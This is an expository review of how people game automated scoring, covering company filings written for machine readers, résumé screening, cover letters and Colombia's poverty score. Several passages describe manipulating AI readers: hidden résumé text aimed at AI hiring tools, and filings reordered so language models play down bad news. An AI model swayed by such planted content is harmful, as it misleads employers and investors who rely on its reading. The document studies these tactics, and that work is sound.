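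The most detailed recent test of concept bottleneck models used images. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, compared an ordinary bird classifier with one that first scores 15 visible attributes. They created two kinds of attack with an image generator. The concept bottleneck model held up better than the ordinary classifier when the attack gradually changed the whole image, but worse when it changed particular attributes. It also altered its answers more often when the changes were random rather than attacks, but only one of these differences was statistically reliable. Both models were almost perfectly stable on an easier set of images.

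If the pattern carries over to text, named concepts would filter out some irrelevant variation but make the model more sensitive to changes in the concepts themselves, which a person gaming the rule would target. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes attacks that remove or add concepts without changing the final label, so the stated reasons for a decision can be wrong even when the decision is unaffected.

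### Predictions from internal concepts

Chen and colleagues fed Reuters news alerts from 2015 to 2024 through a language model and used its 7,278 internal economic features to predict stock returns. In this test, the readable features predicted returns at least as well as the model's ordinary activations, which nobody can read. A portfolio that bought the stocks with the best predictions and bet against those with the worst had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to its volatility) of 5.22 with the readable features and 3.67 with the ordinary activations. With only 50 readable features, the ratio was 3.84.

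The features still predicted the direction of a stock's move with only 51.45% accuracy, compared with 50.90% for the ordinary activations. A portfolio can profit from such a small advantage over many trades, but a lender or employer judging individual applicants with that accuracy would do little better than tossing a coin. A feature can fit its name well and still predict the outcome poorly. *SAE-FiRE* (2025) applies a similar method to transcripts of companies' earnings calls to predict whether earnings will differ from expectations.

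Both studies predict financial results rather than decisions about applicants, and neither examines whether companies changed their wording in response. None of the work on internal concepts described here observed anyone gaming such a feature outside the laboratory. Li and colleagues' search relied on access to the network's internal calculations, which an applicant or a company would rarely have. The altered texts they designed for one model also affected others, but less strongly.

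## Company filings written for machine readers

Companies whose shares trade in the United States file annual reports (Form 10-K) and quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which posts them on its public EDGAR site. Investment firms download these reports in bulk and score the wording with software, so a company's wording can move its share price before anyone reads the report. Luke Ellis, chief executive of the fund manager Man Group, had himself coached to avoid words and phrases that such software might pick up.

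Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, tested whether companies in general do the same. They found that companies with many machine readers make their filings easier for software to process and avoid words that software counts as negative. In the paper's June 2022 draft, which has the same main findings, the changes are small in any one filing but clear across a sample of more than 300,000.

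### Counting machine readers

Outsiders can't see whether a person or a program reads a filing, so Cao and colleagues counted downloads. From 2003 to mid-2017, the SEC published a log of requests to EDGAR, with the internet address behind each one. A request counted as a machine download if it came from an address that fetched the filings of more than 50 companies that day, or if the log attributed it to a web crawler. For each new filing, the researchers averaged the machine downloads that the company's filings from the previous four quarters had received in their first week, then took the logarithm of that average. This measures how much machine readership the company could have expected while writing the new filing.

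Machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports grew from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, and their share of all downloads rose from 39% to 78%. Among investment institutions, Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma downloaded the most. Both are hedge funds that trade on mathematical models, as were three others in the top ten. Still, a download shows only that a program fetched the file, and some programs may have extracted the numbers and ignored the wording.

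Companies also need some idea of who is reading their filings before they can respond. They could check the log, which the SEC released after a delay of about six months, or ask their investor relations staff which shareholders used AI. The main results held when Cao and colleagues used the previous year's download figures, which companies could certainly have known.

Two other measures are based on a company's investors rather than on downloads. One is the share of the company's stock held by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs. The other is the supply of people with information technology degrees in the states where its investors have their headquarters. The second measure is less direct, but a company can hardly influence it.

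### Filings that software can parse

In this research, machine readability is the average of five properties of the file, which have little to do with clear prose: how easily a program can separate tables from text, how easily it can extract numbers, whether tables have proper headings and dividers, whether the filing contains everything it refers to, and how many of its characters are standard. NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) explains that a table can look fine on screen and still score badly because its formatting keeps a program from recognizing it as a table. Cao and colleagues contrast an excerpt from a 2005 filing by the restaurant chain Applebee's, which scored far below average, with one from a 2012 filing by Bank of Hawaii, which scored far above it. A person would notice little difference between the two excerpts in a web browser.

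When a company's expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, the readability of its filings was 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations higher. The 0.24 figure comes from comparing each company with itself over time and adjusting for its size, debt and other characteristics. Downloads by people had no such relationship with readability.

The link could also run the other way, since investment firms may prefer to download files their programs can process. Two further results make that less likely to be the whole explanation. Companies whose machine downloads had grown were slightly more likely to make a large jump in readability the following year, and readability was 0.12 standard deviations higher when the supply of technology graduates near a company's investors was one standard deviation higher. Regulation probably doesn't explain the trend either, because average readability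 rose most steeply before 2009, when the SEC began requiring financial statements in a machine-readable format.

Machine readers seem to speed up trading. Filings with one standard deviation more machine downloads had their first profitable trade 13 to 22 seconds sooner after they appeared, and the effect was stronger for more readable filings. But the gap between buying and selling prices also widened more after filings with more machine downloads, by about 19% of its median size. Dealers apparently widen the gap to protect themselves against traders who learn the news first, which makes trading more expensive for everyone else in those minutes.

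### A public list of negative words

In 2011 the finance scholars Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published lists of words that carry a particular tone in financial documents, including a list of negative words. Until then, researchers had mostly used a general psychological dictionary from Harvard, but nearly three quarters of the words it labels negative, such as "liability", are not negative in a financial report. The new list became the leading one for software that scores financial text.

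Anyone could now see which words counted against a filing and work out its score. For companies, this was much like a lender publishing the features in its scorecard. The disclosure was partial, because investors still kept secret how they turned that score into trades.

Cao and colleagues compared filings from 2004 to 2010 with filings from 2012 to 2016. If companies were writing for machines, those with many machine readers should have cut back on the newly listed words after 2011. Their use of the Harvard words should not have changed in the same way, since that list had been available for years. The table compares each company with itself over time, with the results converted to words per 10,000.

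| Words counted | Average filing | Effect of one standard deviation more machine downloads, 2004–2010 | Additional effect, 2012–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loughran–McDonald negative | 163 | −3 | −9 |
| Harvard negative | 404 | −1 | +5 |

The drop of 9 words is about 5% of the average. It was 11 words when the researchers compared companies within an industry instead of with themselves. Because the two lists overlap, removing a newly listed word can lower both counts. The count of Harvard words rose instead, so companies may have replaced some newly listed words with synonyms that only the older list counts as negative.

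The third of filings with the most machine downloads and the third with the fewest followed parallel paths until 2011 and separated afterwards, which makes a gradual change in business writing a less likely explanation for the before-and-after difference. The publication date is also unlikely to have matched some other change by coincidence, because academic papers in finance take an unpredictable time to appear. A draft had been online since 2009, which makes publication a slightly less exact cutoff, but other researchers had cited it only ten times before 2011, compared with 243 times by 2013.

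The words with the largest percentage drops in use included "restatement", "declined", "misstatement", "closure", "late" and "alleged". Companies' use of the ten most avoided words fell by 10% to 35%. These figures cover all filings, and part of the decline may reflect better times after the financial crisis, when companies had fewer closures to report. Cao and colleagues therefore repeated the main test while allowing for misstatements, bankruptcies and forced departures of chief executives, and the result hardly changed.

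Loughran and McDonald had also listed words that suggest lawsuits, uncertainty, weak commitment ("possibly") and strong commitment ("must"). Companies with many machine readers used fewer words of all four kinds after 2011. For lawsuit words, an increase of one standard deviation in machine downloads went with a drop of 0.19 standard deviations in use. The drop in both weak and strong commitment words makes sense if companies were working from the published lists, since Loughran and McDonald had found that investors reacted badly to both. It is hard to explain as a general turn towards optimism.

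### Which companies reacted most

As in the earlier models of gaming, companies in Cao and colleagues' model weigh the benefit of changing a feature against its cost. A company chooses how much positive tone, a, to add, and gives its share price a weight of k. Adding tone costs c₁a², because it can lead to lawsuits and damage the company's reputation. If traders do not fully correct for the added tone, the company does best with

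a = kΣ₀ / (4c₁(Σ₀ + Σ)),

where Σ₀ is the uncertainty about the company's value and Σ is the noise that a program adds when it parses the filing badly. A greater need to raise money increases k and the tone, while a higher legal risk increases c₁ and lowers the tone. Less noise raises the tone, because traders rely more on a signal they can read clearly. If Σ starts out equal to Σ₀, removing all the noise doubles the tone the company chooses. So even harmless improvements in formatting make it more worthwhile to slant the words.

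The data roughly fit these predictions. Among companies in industries with a high risk of litigation, an increase of one standard deviation in machine downloads was associated with an extra drop after 2011 of about 10 Loughran–McDonald words per 10,000, relative to Harvard words. Among other companies, the drop was about 16. The drop was 18 for companies about to raise a lot of money and 13 for the rest, although chance could more easily explain that difference (p = 0.071). Companies about to raise a lot of money also did more to make their files easier to parse in response to machine readers, and that difference is statistically significant.

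### Sentences and voices

Google's language model BERT, released in 2018, classifies whole sentences, so it gives companies no list of words to avoid. Companies could still have tested drafts on it, and Cao and colleagues mention anecdotal reports of investor relations departments checking drafts with software. The researchers used FinBERT, the financial version of BERT, to measure the share of negative sentences in management's discussion and analysis, the part of the annual report in which managers explain the results. After 2018, that share fell more at companies with more AI-equipped owners, and at companies whose investors were based near more technology graduates.

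This is weaker evidence than the word-list test. It covers only one year of filings after the event, 2019. The version of FinBERT that scored the filings dates from 2020, so companies could not have tuned their text to it. Cioboata and Bildea also found that FinBERT often misses changes in meaning. Companies with such owners may have become less gloomy in 2019 for some other reason.

Managers may also adjust how they sound. Cao and colleagues used software to rate the emotion in managers' voices in 43,462 recordings of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with analysts. An increase of one standard deviation in machine downloads was associated with a voice 0.28 standard deviations more positive, even after allowing for how far earnings had beaten or missed forecasts. The link with excitement was much weaker. With no sudden event like the publication of the word list, the researchers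 couldn't compare voices before and after, so companies with many machine readers may simply employ more polished speakers.

### Were investors misled?

The word-list test is good evidence that companies change their wording when a feature list becomes public. It doesn't show whether the changes are gaming, in Cofone and Strandburg's sense of winning an unwarranted result. Making a filing easier to parse wins nothing undeserved, and Cao and colleagues describe it as innocuous or even welcome. Changes in wording are harder to judge. A company that replaces "losses declined" with "results improved" removes two negative words without changing the facts, and software that counts words will then rate it more accurately. But a company may also avoid "restatement" to draw attention away from corrected accounts, and a word count cannot distinguish the two cases.

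Negative words in company filings predicted share returns less well after 2011, as one would expect if the words had become less informative. But Cao and colleagues point out that published trading signals often weaken anyway because more investors trade on them. They did not test whether investors overpaid for the shares of companies that had cleaned up their wording.

Companies with low legal risk changed their filings more than others, and companies in need of money probably did too. Two filings with the same score may therefore come from companies with different amounts of bad news, which is Frankel and Kartik's problem of muddled information.

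Machine readers seem to have the opposite effect on the numbers in the same filings, making misreporting less likely. Cao, Liang and Moon (2023), in *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting Decisions*, estimated the risk of misreporting with a machine-learning model trained to recognize accounts that companies later had to correct. When the share of downloads made by machines was one standard deviation higher, this risk was 10% lower, and the chance of a high-risk rating was 31% lower. A manager who invents sales can adjust a few other figures to satisfy a simple formula, but a more flexible model may flag that sales grew while the workforce did not. Consistent with this, machine readership had no clear link to the kinds of misreporting that simple formulas already detect.

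A lower risk score could be the result of gaming if managers had learned to hide misreporting from such models. Cao, Liang and Moon therefore also looked at actual misstatements and found fewer of them where machine readership was higher. This helps address the concern, but a misstatement enters the data only after someone discovers it, so the best-hidden ones would be missing. They also found that the estimated risk fell at retailers once satellite images of them became available to investors. Investors can use these images to count the cars in a retailer's parking lots, which makes sales harder to fake than the wording of a filing.

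### Filings for chatbots

Investors now also ask general-purpose chatbots about filings, and a company can influence the answers by reordering the text. Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, has students practise this in class, according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026). The students may not rewrite a filing, but they may move its paragraphs and sections to get a more favourable response from a language model. This works because some models give less weight to the middle of a long document. Other students then try to undo the bias, for example through how they phrase their questions.

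The exercise shows that the order of a filing's contents can matter, which fits Liu and Liu's finding that facts influence a model's judgment less in long filings. Bloomberg Government reports that some companies already draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down bad news. It names no such company and gives no figures, so it is unclear how common the practice is.

In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As*, Keren Bar-Hava of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem describes asking ChatGPT and Gemini to score 80 management discussions published by 20 large American companies from 2021 to 2024. One score, from 0 to 5, rates how well a text suits machine readers, based on its keywords, structure, impersonal tone and consistency. The other rates signs of manipulation, such as vague promises, repeated positive words, missing performance figures and cheerful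 language despite poor results. The first score rose steadily over the four years. The second was higher at companies with losses or worsening cash flow. By 2024, more than 60% of the companies scored high on both.

The sample had only 20 companies, so 60% is 12 of them. Weak companies also scored higher on manipulation partly because of how the scoring works, since only a company with poor results can sound cheerful despite them. A well-organized, consistent text may suit machines because its writers wanted people to understand it. Bar-Hava reports that the two chatbots mostly agreed, but both could be wrong, and she doesn't compare their scores with human ratings. The scores could help a regulator decide which filings to read first, but they are poor evidence of what the companies intended.

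*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026), a larger study, finds that passages about AI in SEC filings grew about sixfold between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, while passages describing AI in actual use grew only about threefold. The share reporting actual use fell from roughly one passage in four to one in seven. An investor who used the number of AI mentions as a feature would have overestimated how fast companies' reported use of AI was growing. Companies may have added the passages to impress people or warn them of risks, and we can't tell from the count whether they were writing for machines.

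### Companies that say less

A company can also respond to machine readers by publishing less. Managers may choose whether to issue forecasts of their company's results, and Bertomeu and co-authors argue in *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* that AI tools give managers a reason not to issue them.

In the model, a human reader sometimes overlooks a forecast, so investors who see none can't tell whether the company is hiding bad news or they missed its forecast. An AI tool never overlooks a forecast but occasionally invents one. Invented forecasts make silence more attractive in two ways. A company hiding bad news may benefit if the tool invents a forecast that makes its news look good. And investors who know that their tools invent forecasts will react less to real ones, so a company with moderately good news gains less by publishing it.

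To test this, Bertomeu and co-authors compared companies whose analysts had technical skills or degrees with companies whose analysts had neither, from 2021 to 2023. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the companies with technical analysts issued fewer forecasts, a drop equal to 19.8% of the average rate. Forecast rates in the two groups had moved in parallel before then. The drop was greater at companies with foreign operations, where an AI tool has more unrelated material to confuse with company news. Analysts also reacted less to the forecasts companies still issued. Share prices reflected published news faster, but the researchers found no significant increase in the total information in prices, and they warn that the period was short.

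Whether AI caused the drop is uncertain, because an analyst's training only roughly indicates whether she uses AI. A survey that Bertomeu and co-authors cite found that 46% of workers with science and technology degrees used generative AI at work, but so did 40% of those with degrees in business, economics or communication. They also acknowledge that companies with technical analysts may have faced more disruption from AI itself, which would make those companies' results harder to forecast.

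A randomized experiment in China, described in Lin (2025), *Corporate Communication with AI-Equipped Investors*, avoids that problem. Chinese companies hold online conferences where investors type questions to managers. The researchers sent each company the same four questions about its results, prospects and industry, and used a computer to randomize whether the questions seemed to come from a person or a machine. The machine version used robotic phrasing, labels such as "inquiry-001" and, where the site allowed it, a chatbot's profile picture.

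*Talk to AI-Equipped Investors* (Ni, 2025) covered 2,722 companies and found that managers were 13% less likely to answer a question when the questioner was identified as AI. They most often avoided questions about current conditions in their industry. Ni found that the effect was stronger when a picture identified the questioner as AI than when only the wording did, and weaker at state-owned companies.

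The researchers randomly assigned companies to each version, so the difference in answers must come from how the questions looked. It is less clear why this mattered. Managers may have feared what an investor using AI would do with the answer, or they may have mistaken a robotic message for spam. The first explanation is weakened by the fact that the conferences are public, so any investor can feed an answer to a human question into a machine. The researchers registered the trial in September 2025, three months after the last conference, so the registration does not prove that they chose their outcomes in advance.

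### When AI writes the text

Companies now also use language models to write, which could make it easy to produce wording that scoring programs rate highly. *More Than Human* used language models to detect AI-generated text in earnings calls from 2015 to 2024. Such text was more positive and more sophisticated than the rest. But managers with stronger motives to mislead investors used less of it, the opposite of what we would expect if it were mainly a tool for deception. Calls with more AI-generated text were also associated with smaller errors in analysts' forecasts and a narrower gap between buying and selling prices. The benefits were greater when the chief executive's own style was unclear or inconsistent, which suggests that AI helped some managers explain themselves.

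*The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure*, a dissertation, finds that AI-like text increased in managers' prepared remarks after the release of GPT-4 in early 2023, but not in their answers to questions. This text was more positive, less uncertain and more forward-looking than other text, and more common at smaller and younger companies. The dissertation's evidence on market responses conflicts with studies that find AI text more persuasive than human text. Investors who score tone can use the difference between the two parts of a call, because unscripted answers are harder to polish in advance.

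AI-written text can also lose information without any intent to deceive. Esade's *When AI writes risk*, a summary by researchers who studied the risk sections of SEC filings, warns that investors can learn less from a section that reads like every other. If investors come to expect such sections, they may stop reading them carefully. A feature based on the text would then lose its value even though no company had tried to game it.

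### The regulator's response

The SEC's recent concerns about AI and about filings mostly don't involve companies writing for machine readers. Its enforcement chief has said the agency is looking for fraudsters who use AI to deceive people on social media and for companies that fail to disclose their own use of AI properly, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, is considering cuts to the required disclosures on executive pay and risk factors. SEC officials told Bloomberg Government that long filings are costly to prepare and can discourage companies from going public.

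Levy thinks the campaign against long filings is increasingly irrelevant now that AI can read them, and that the SEC should study how managers try to bias AI readings of filings. Shorter filings would give managers fewer places to bury bad news, but would also omit facts that investors could use to check a company's tone.

*Agentic AI, Corporate Communication, and Market Integrity* (2026), a policy letter from the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, argues that existing rules on disclosure and market abuse are broadly adequate for companies that use AI to draft reports and answer investors. It recommends that regulators spell out what they expect in practice. The risks it lists include inaccurate statements, leaks of sensitive information, and personalized answers that give some investors more information than others.

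## Job applications and automated assessment

Job applicants rarely know what an employer's software measures, whereas a company can look up which words count against its annual report. Some applicants guess what the software measures and present themselves accordingly. Others let a language model write the application, which makes polished, specific writing so easy to produce that employers learn less from it.

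### One résumé through screening

Suppose a woman applies for a job as a data analyst. The employer's software extracts the text of her résumé, sorts it into employers, dates, degrees and skills, and scores features like these (the results are invented):

| Feature | How the system gets it | Her result |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords and skills | Compares her words with the job posting | 3 of 5 required skills |
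| Work history | Adds up dates and looks for gaps | 4 years, with a one-year gap |
| Fit to a written rubric | Asks a language model questions such as "Has she led a project?" | 3 of 4 |
| Tone | Asks a language model to rate her summary | "Modest" |
| Personality | Uses a questionnaire, game or recorded interview | 5.4 of 7 for analytical thinking |

A recruiter then sees her name in a ranked list. She lost a point for keywords because she wrote "database queries" where the posting asks for "SQL", the usual language for writing them. A language model would probably recognize the skill, but a simple keyword filter does not. She can correct this error by adding "SQL", but someone who has never written a query can game the filter just as easily by doing the same.

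Automated hiring systems could count a gap in work history against an applicant, even if she spent that time caring for a parent. The World Economic Forum's *Automated hiring systems are ‘hiding’ candidates from recruiters* (2021) cites an estimate by Harvard Business School and Accenture that such systems were filtering out 27 million people in the United States, with caregivers and immigrants among the groups they overlooked most.

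Roughly 90% of employers now use AI to filter or rank résumés, according to a World Economic Forum figure cited in The Star (2025). Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* notes that recruiters often dispute that software rejects applicants before a human looks. But a low rank has much the same effect as a rejection if the recruiter stops reading after the first fifty names.

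### How common hidden text is

Some résumés contain text that software reads but people do not see. The Star reported in October 2025 that ManpowerGroup, the largest American staffing firm, finds such text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. According to Entrepreneur, the hiring platform Greenhouse found it in 1% of the résumés it processed in the first half of 2025.

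Researchers at Duke University and elsewhere found hidden hacks aimed at AI hiring tools in at least 1% of 200,000 résumés that the platform hireEZ received between July 2019 and December 2025. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) reports that the number of cases rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025, so the recent share is probably higher than the average for the whole period.

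People admit to using hidden text far more often than scans detect it. Fortune (2025) reports that 41% of the 1,200 American job seekers in a Greenhouse survey said they had used it. A survey can count anyone who has ever tried the trick, while a scan counts individual résumés. Some respondents may also have been thinking of other uses of AI. The scans are a better guide to what employers receive, though they miss any hidden text their software doesn't recognize. None of these figures shows whether hidden text gets anyone hired, but recruiters told Built In that it doesn't.

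### Guessing at the criteria

In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) tested whether people describe themselves differently when they expect AI to assess them. Across 12 studies with 13,342 participants, people facing AI assessment tended to present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive.

In one study, 1,138 people completed two surveys and rated how analytically they approach tasks, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first survey, the average was 5.42 among people who expected no assessment, 5.60 among those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 among those who expected an AI assessor. If the first group's answers are closest to the truth, people exaggerated more than twice as much for AI as for a human.

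With a hypothetical passing score of 6, 27% of participants would have passed only under AI assessment. That figure overstates the effect of AI, because people's answers vary somewhat between surveys anyway, and it does not subtract those who would have passed only under human assessment.

In another study, participants' answers determined whether they could join a research pool. They ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the analytical attributes had a median sum of 16 when an algorithm was judging and 18 when a person was. An even mix of the two types gives 18. The difference is modest, equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up two places. The researchers also advertised two identical jobs on the freelancing site Upwork. The 278 applicants described themselves as slightly more analytical for the job with an AI assessor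 (4.41 against 4.02), but the site did not allow strict random assignment.

The effect seems to come from a belief that AI values analysis over intuition. When Goergen and colleagues asked participants to write down why an algorithm might be able to judge emotion and intuition, the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. Telling people that a human would make the final decision weakened the effect but did not remove it.

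Nobody had told these participants how the assessment worked. Like the Kenyans who had to guess at a hidden rule, they changed their behavior anyway, perhaps in the wrong direction. An employer looking for empathy may therefore see less of it because applicants know that AI is involved. New laws increasingly require employers to tell them. In *Harvard Business Review*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) advise companies to say what their AI evaluates. That would correct mistaken guesses, but it would also tell applicants what to exaggerate.

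### Cover letters that take no effort

A cover letter written for one particular job used to be informative because it took time. Suppose each applicant thinks a better chance at a job is worth half an hour's work. A capable programmer who understands the job needs 15 minutes to write a letter about it, and a weaker one needs an hour. Only the capable programmer writes one, so the employer can find her by looking for letters written specifically for the job. The economist Michael Spence described such signals in 1973.

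If a language model writes the letter in a minute, both applicants send one, and the letter no longer helps the employer tell them apart. Raising the standard, as the lender did with its cutoff, doesn't help because both applicants can meet a stricter standard just as easily.

Two research teams studied this change on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. In April 2023 the site gave many of them a tool that writes the proposal in one click. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used a language model to rate how well proposals for coding jobs fitted the job post. Before language models were common, tailoring a proposal better by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, and bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it predicted how much effort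 workers had put into applying, and effort predicted whether they would complete the job. Once language models had spread, tailoring no longer predicted completion, and employers were willing to pay much less for it.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, measured tailoring by shared keywords. Each word w in a text gets the weight

(frequency of w in the text) × log(N / (1 + n)),

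where N is the number of texts in the data and n is the number that contain w. Rare words therefore count more than common ones. The score is the cosine similarity between the weights for the letter and those for the job post, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical weights. One employer wanted a horizontally scrolling section on a website. A letter from the AI tool began by repeating that request and scored 0.54, compared with an average of about 0.11 before the tool existed. Anyone can raise this feature by copying the job post, and the tool did so automatically.

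The data cover more than 5 million proposals for programming and marketing jobs, about 17% of them written with the tool after its launch. Using it raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, and access to it most helped workers who had previously sent generic letters. The link between tailoring and getting a callback (a private chat with the employer) fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and getting an offer disappeared.

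| Proposals | Increase in callback chance for 0.1 more tailoring |
|---|---|
| Before the tool | 0.38 percentage points |
| Afterwards, written without it | 0.24 points |
| Afterwards, written with it | 0.11 points |

Employers could not see who had used the tool, so workers who did not use it also got less credit for their letters, though some of them may have used ChatGPT, which was already available. These are before-and-after comparisons, and OpenAI had released the more capable GPT-4 a month before the tool appeared, so the tool may not have caused the whole decline. Cui and colleagues found that callbacks rose by about 5% for workers with access to the tool, but this result did not hold up in robustness checks.

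Employers turned to workers' reputation scores, which summarize past jobs and reviews on the site and were harder to produce. The link between these scores and callbacks grew 22% stronger. This favors established workers over newcomers, regardless of ability.

Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals carried no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Able workers tended to charge more, so they were at a disadvantage when employers could compare little besides price.

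But Cui and colleagues found no change in wages, hiring or the share of jobs completed in the months after the tool arrived. The two findings are compatible because the simulation removed the signal entirely, while the tool only weakened it. Employers can also hire the same number of people but choose less able ones. Reputation may be a poor replacement for the signal, since first-time job seekers have no reputation score, and Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability.

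### Résumés judged by the model that wrote them

Employers can also use language models to read what other language models wrote. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, collected 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. They had nine models write a new opening summary for each résumé from the rest of its text, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the human one. The candidate's qualifications were the same in both.

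After adjustment for measurable differences in writing quality, the five largest open and commercial models chose their own summaries more often than human-written ones, by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had the largest gap, choosing its own about 91% of the time. Three of the models still chose their own summaries when human raters thought the human-written one was better. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates whose summary came from the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist.

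When models chose between their own summaries and another model's, their preference for their own was weaker and inconsistent, and GPT-4o favored DeepSeek-V3's. Much of the advantage may therefore come from sounding like any capable language model, so the results do not mean that applicants should find out which one an employer uses. The models also saw only the summaries, and the rest of the résumé would probably dilute the effect in real screening. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier.

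Telling GPT-4o, the screening model, to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text lowered its rate of choosing its own version from about 91% to 80%. Adding the votes of two small models lowered the rate to 65%. However, Xu and colleagues measured only the bias, and a panel with weak models could also make more mistakes about who is qualified.

An applicant who can't afford a good language model, or doesn't know how to use one, is at a disadvantage in this kind of screening. *Two Tickets Are Better than One*, a 2025 paper by Cohen and co-authors, proposes that the employer's system rewrite each submitted résumé with a language model and consider both versions. Every applicant would then have at least one well-written version, but rewriting doesn't show which of a résumé's claims are true.

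### When AI help makes applicants easier to judge

Polished writing has always been an imperfect sign of ability, especially for applicants writing in a second language. Software that corrects their grammar helps employers judge their ability more accurately. Cui and colleagues cite a study by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton in which help with writing, mainly spelling and grammar, made job seekers more likely to be hired without making employers less satisfied with them.

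Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, explain when AI help makes screening better or worse. In their model, the quality of an application is

s = a + e + g + ε,

where a is effort, e is expertise, g is the boost from AI and ε is noise. Everyone ends up choosing the same effort, so what matters is who gets the larger boost. In this example, expertise and noise each have a variance of 1, the boost has a variance of 0.25, and its correlation with expertise is 0.8, 0 or −0.8:

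| Situation | Share of the variation in expertise that the application reveals |
|---|---|
| No AI | 50% |
| Experts gain more from AI | 64% |
| Gains are unrelated to expertise | 44% |
| Novices gain more from AI | 25% |

To find out which case is realistic, Cowgill and colleagues ran experiments in 2023 in which 343 people wrote job applications or business pitches. Each person wrote about a field they had worked in and one they had not, first alone and then with ChatGPT. Another 801 people with relevant experience estimated the chance that each writer was an expert. They knew whether ChatGPT had helped.

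ChatGPT raised the ratings of the texts by 4% to 6% and made them more alike. Novices gained slightly more than experts, and screening errors rose by 4% to 9%. But those percentages come from logarithmic measures, and the average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could be chance. The evaluators were poor judges even without ChatGPT, since answering "50%" every time would have given a lower error of 0.25.

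The pattern reversed for writers from countries where English is not a main language. Among them, experts gained more from ChatGPT than novices, perhaps because they knew enough of their field's English vocabulary to guide it. The typical squared error fell by about 16% for this group and rose by about 19% for writers from English-speaking countries. A second measure, the evaluators' uncertainty, showed no clear difference between the groups. Today's models need less guidance than ChatGPT did in 2023, so novices may now gain as much as experts.

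AI help is most likely to improve screening when it removes language errors that have nothing to do with the job, and most likely to harm it when it supplies the knowledge or effort the employer was trying to detect. The same tool can do both, and an employer can't tell from the finished letter which kind of help the applicant received.

Evaluators in the experiments were willing to pay 6% to 9% more for other evidence, such as a background check, when applicants had used ChatGPT. In a follow-up survey about hiring, they most often preferred interviews. Interviews are harder to fake than letters, but Fortune reports that 65% of American hiring managers told Greenhouse they had caught applicants using AI deceptively, for example by reading answers from an AI-written script.

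## Credit scores and benefit eligibility

Job applicants mostly have to guess how software will judge them. Poverty scores and credit scores vary more in how much is disclosed. Some governments never release their formulas, while the owner of one German credit score publishes the points for each criterion. Mayors, loan officers and mortgage lenders have gamed these scores, as well as the people being assessed, and they often knew more about the rule than those people did.

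### Colombia's poverty score

In the early 1990s Colombia decided to direct more of its social spending to the poor and needed a way to find them. From 1994 to 2003, municipalities sent interviewers door to door in poorer neighborhoods to conduct the SISBEN, or Census of the Poor. A formula turned about 24 answers on housing, utilities, schooling, income and family members into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. An urban family with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidized health insurance, the largest program that used the score.

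The national government supplied the questionnaire and the scoring software, but each municipality chose when to hold interviews and processed the answers itself. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. Camacho and Conover (2011) documented what followed in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*. The figures below come from a draft of that paper (Camacho and Conover, 2010), which covers about 18 million people in urban areas.

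If nobody manipulates a score, roughly as many families should land just above the eligibility cutoff as just below it. That was true in Colombia until 1997, but from 1998 the number of families dropped sharply just above the cutoff of 47, and the gap widened over the following years. National household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose answers didn't affect benefits, show no such drop when scored with the same formula, so neither the 1999 recession nor a real change in poverty explains it. Camacho and Conover scored all of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump at 47, so the formula itself doesn't create the drop either.

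Most families' scores matched the ones recalculated from their recorded answers. The number of families also dropped at 47 in the recalculated scores, so in most places someone had changed the answers and let the software calculate the score. About 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers, and 97% of them scored below the eligibility cutoff, compared with half of the people in the 1993 household survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. All of them scored 31, with the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor and data entry person. They lived in different neighborhoods, so neighbors copying each other's answers could not explain the match.

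Individual families also cheated, reportedly by hiding their belongings or borrowing children for the interview. But the scale of the cheating suggests that local politicians were involved, since they could expect votes in return for health insurance. The drop at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, but only in the six months before an election. Before officials had the formula, some politicians instead held more interviews around election time, because many residents believed that an interview was enough to qualify.

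Camacho and Conover estimate that about 3 million people, in a country of 40 million, had their scores changed. That is a third of the number who should have qualified according to the surveys, and the changes cost about 7% of the health and social security budget. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it assumes that the formula measured need correctly. If some of those 3 million were poor people the formula had missed, changing their answers corrected an error, though perhaps only for people with the right political connections.

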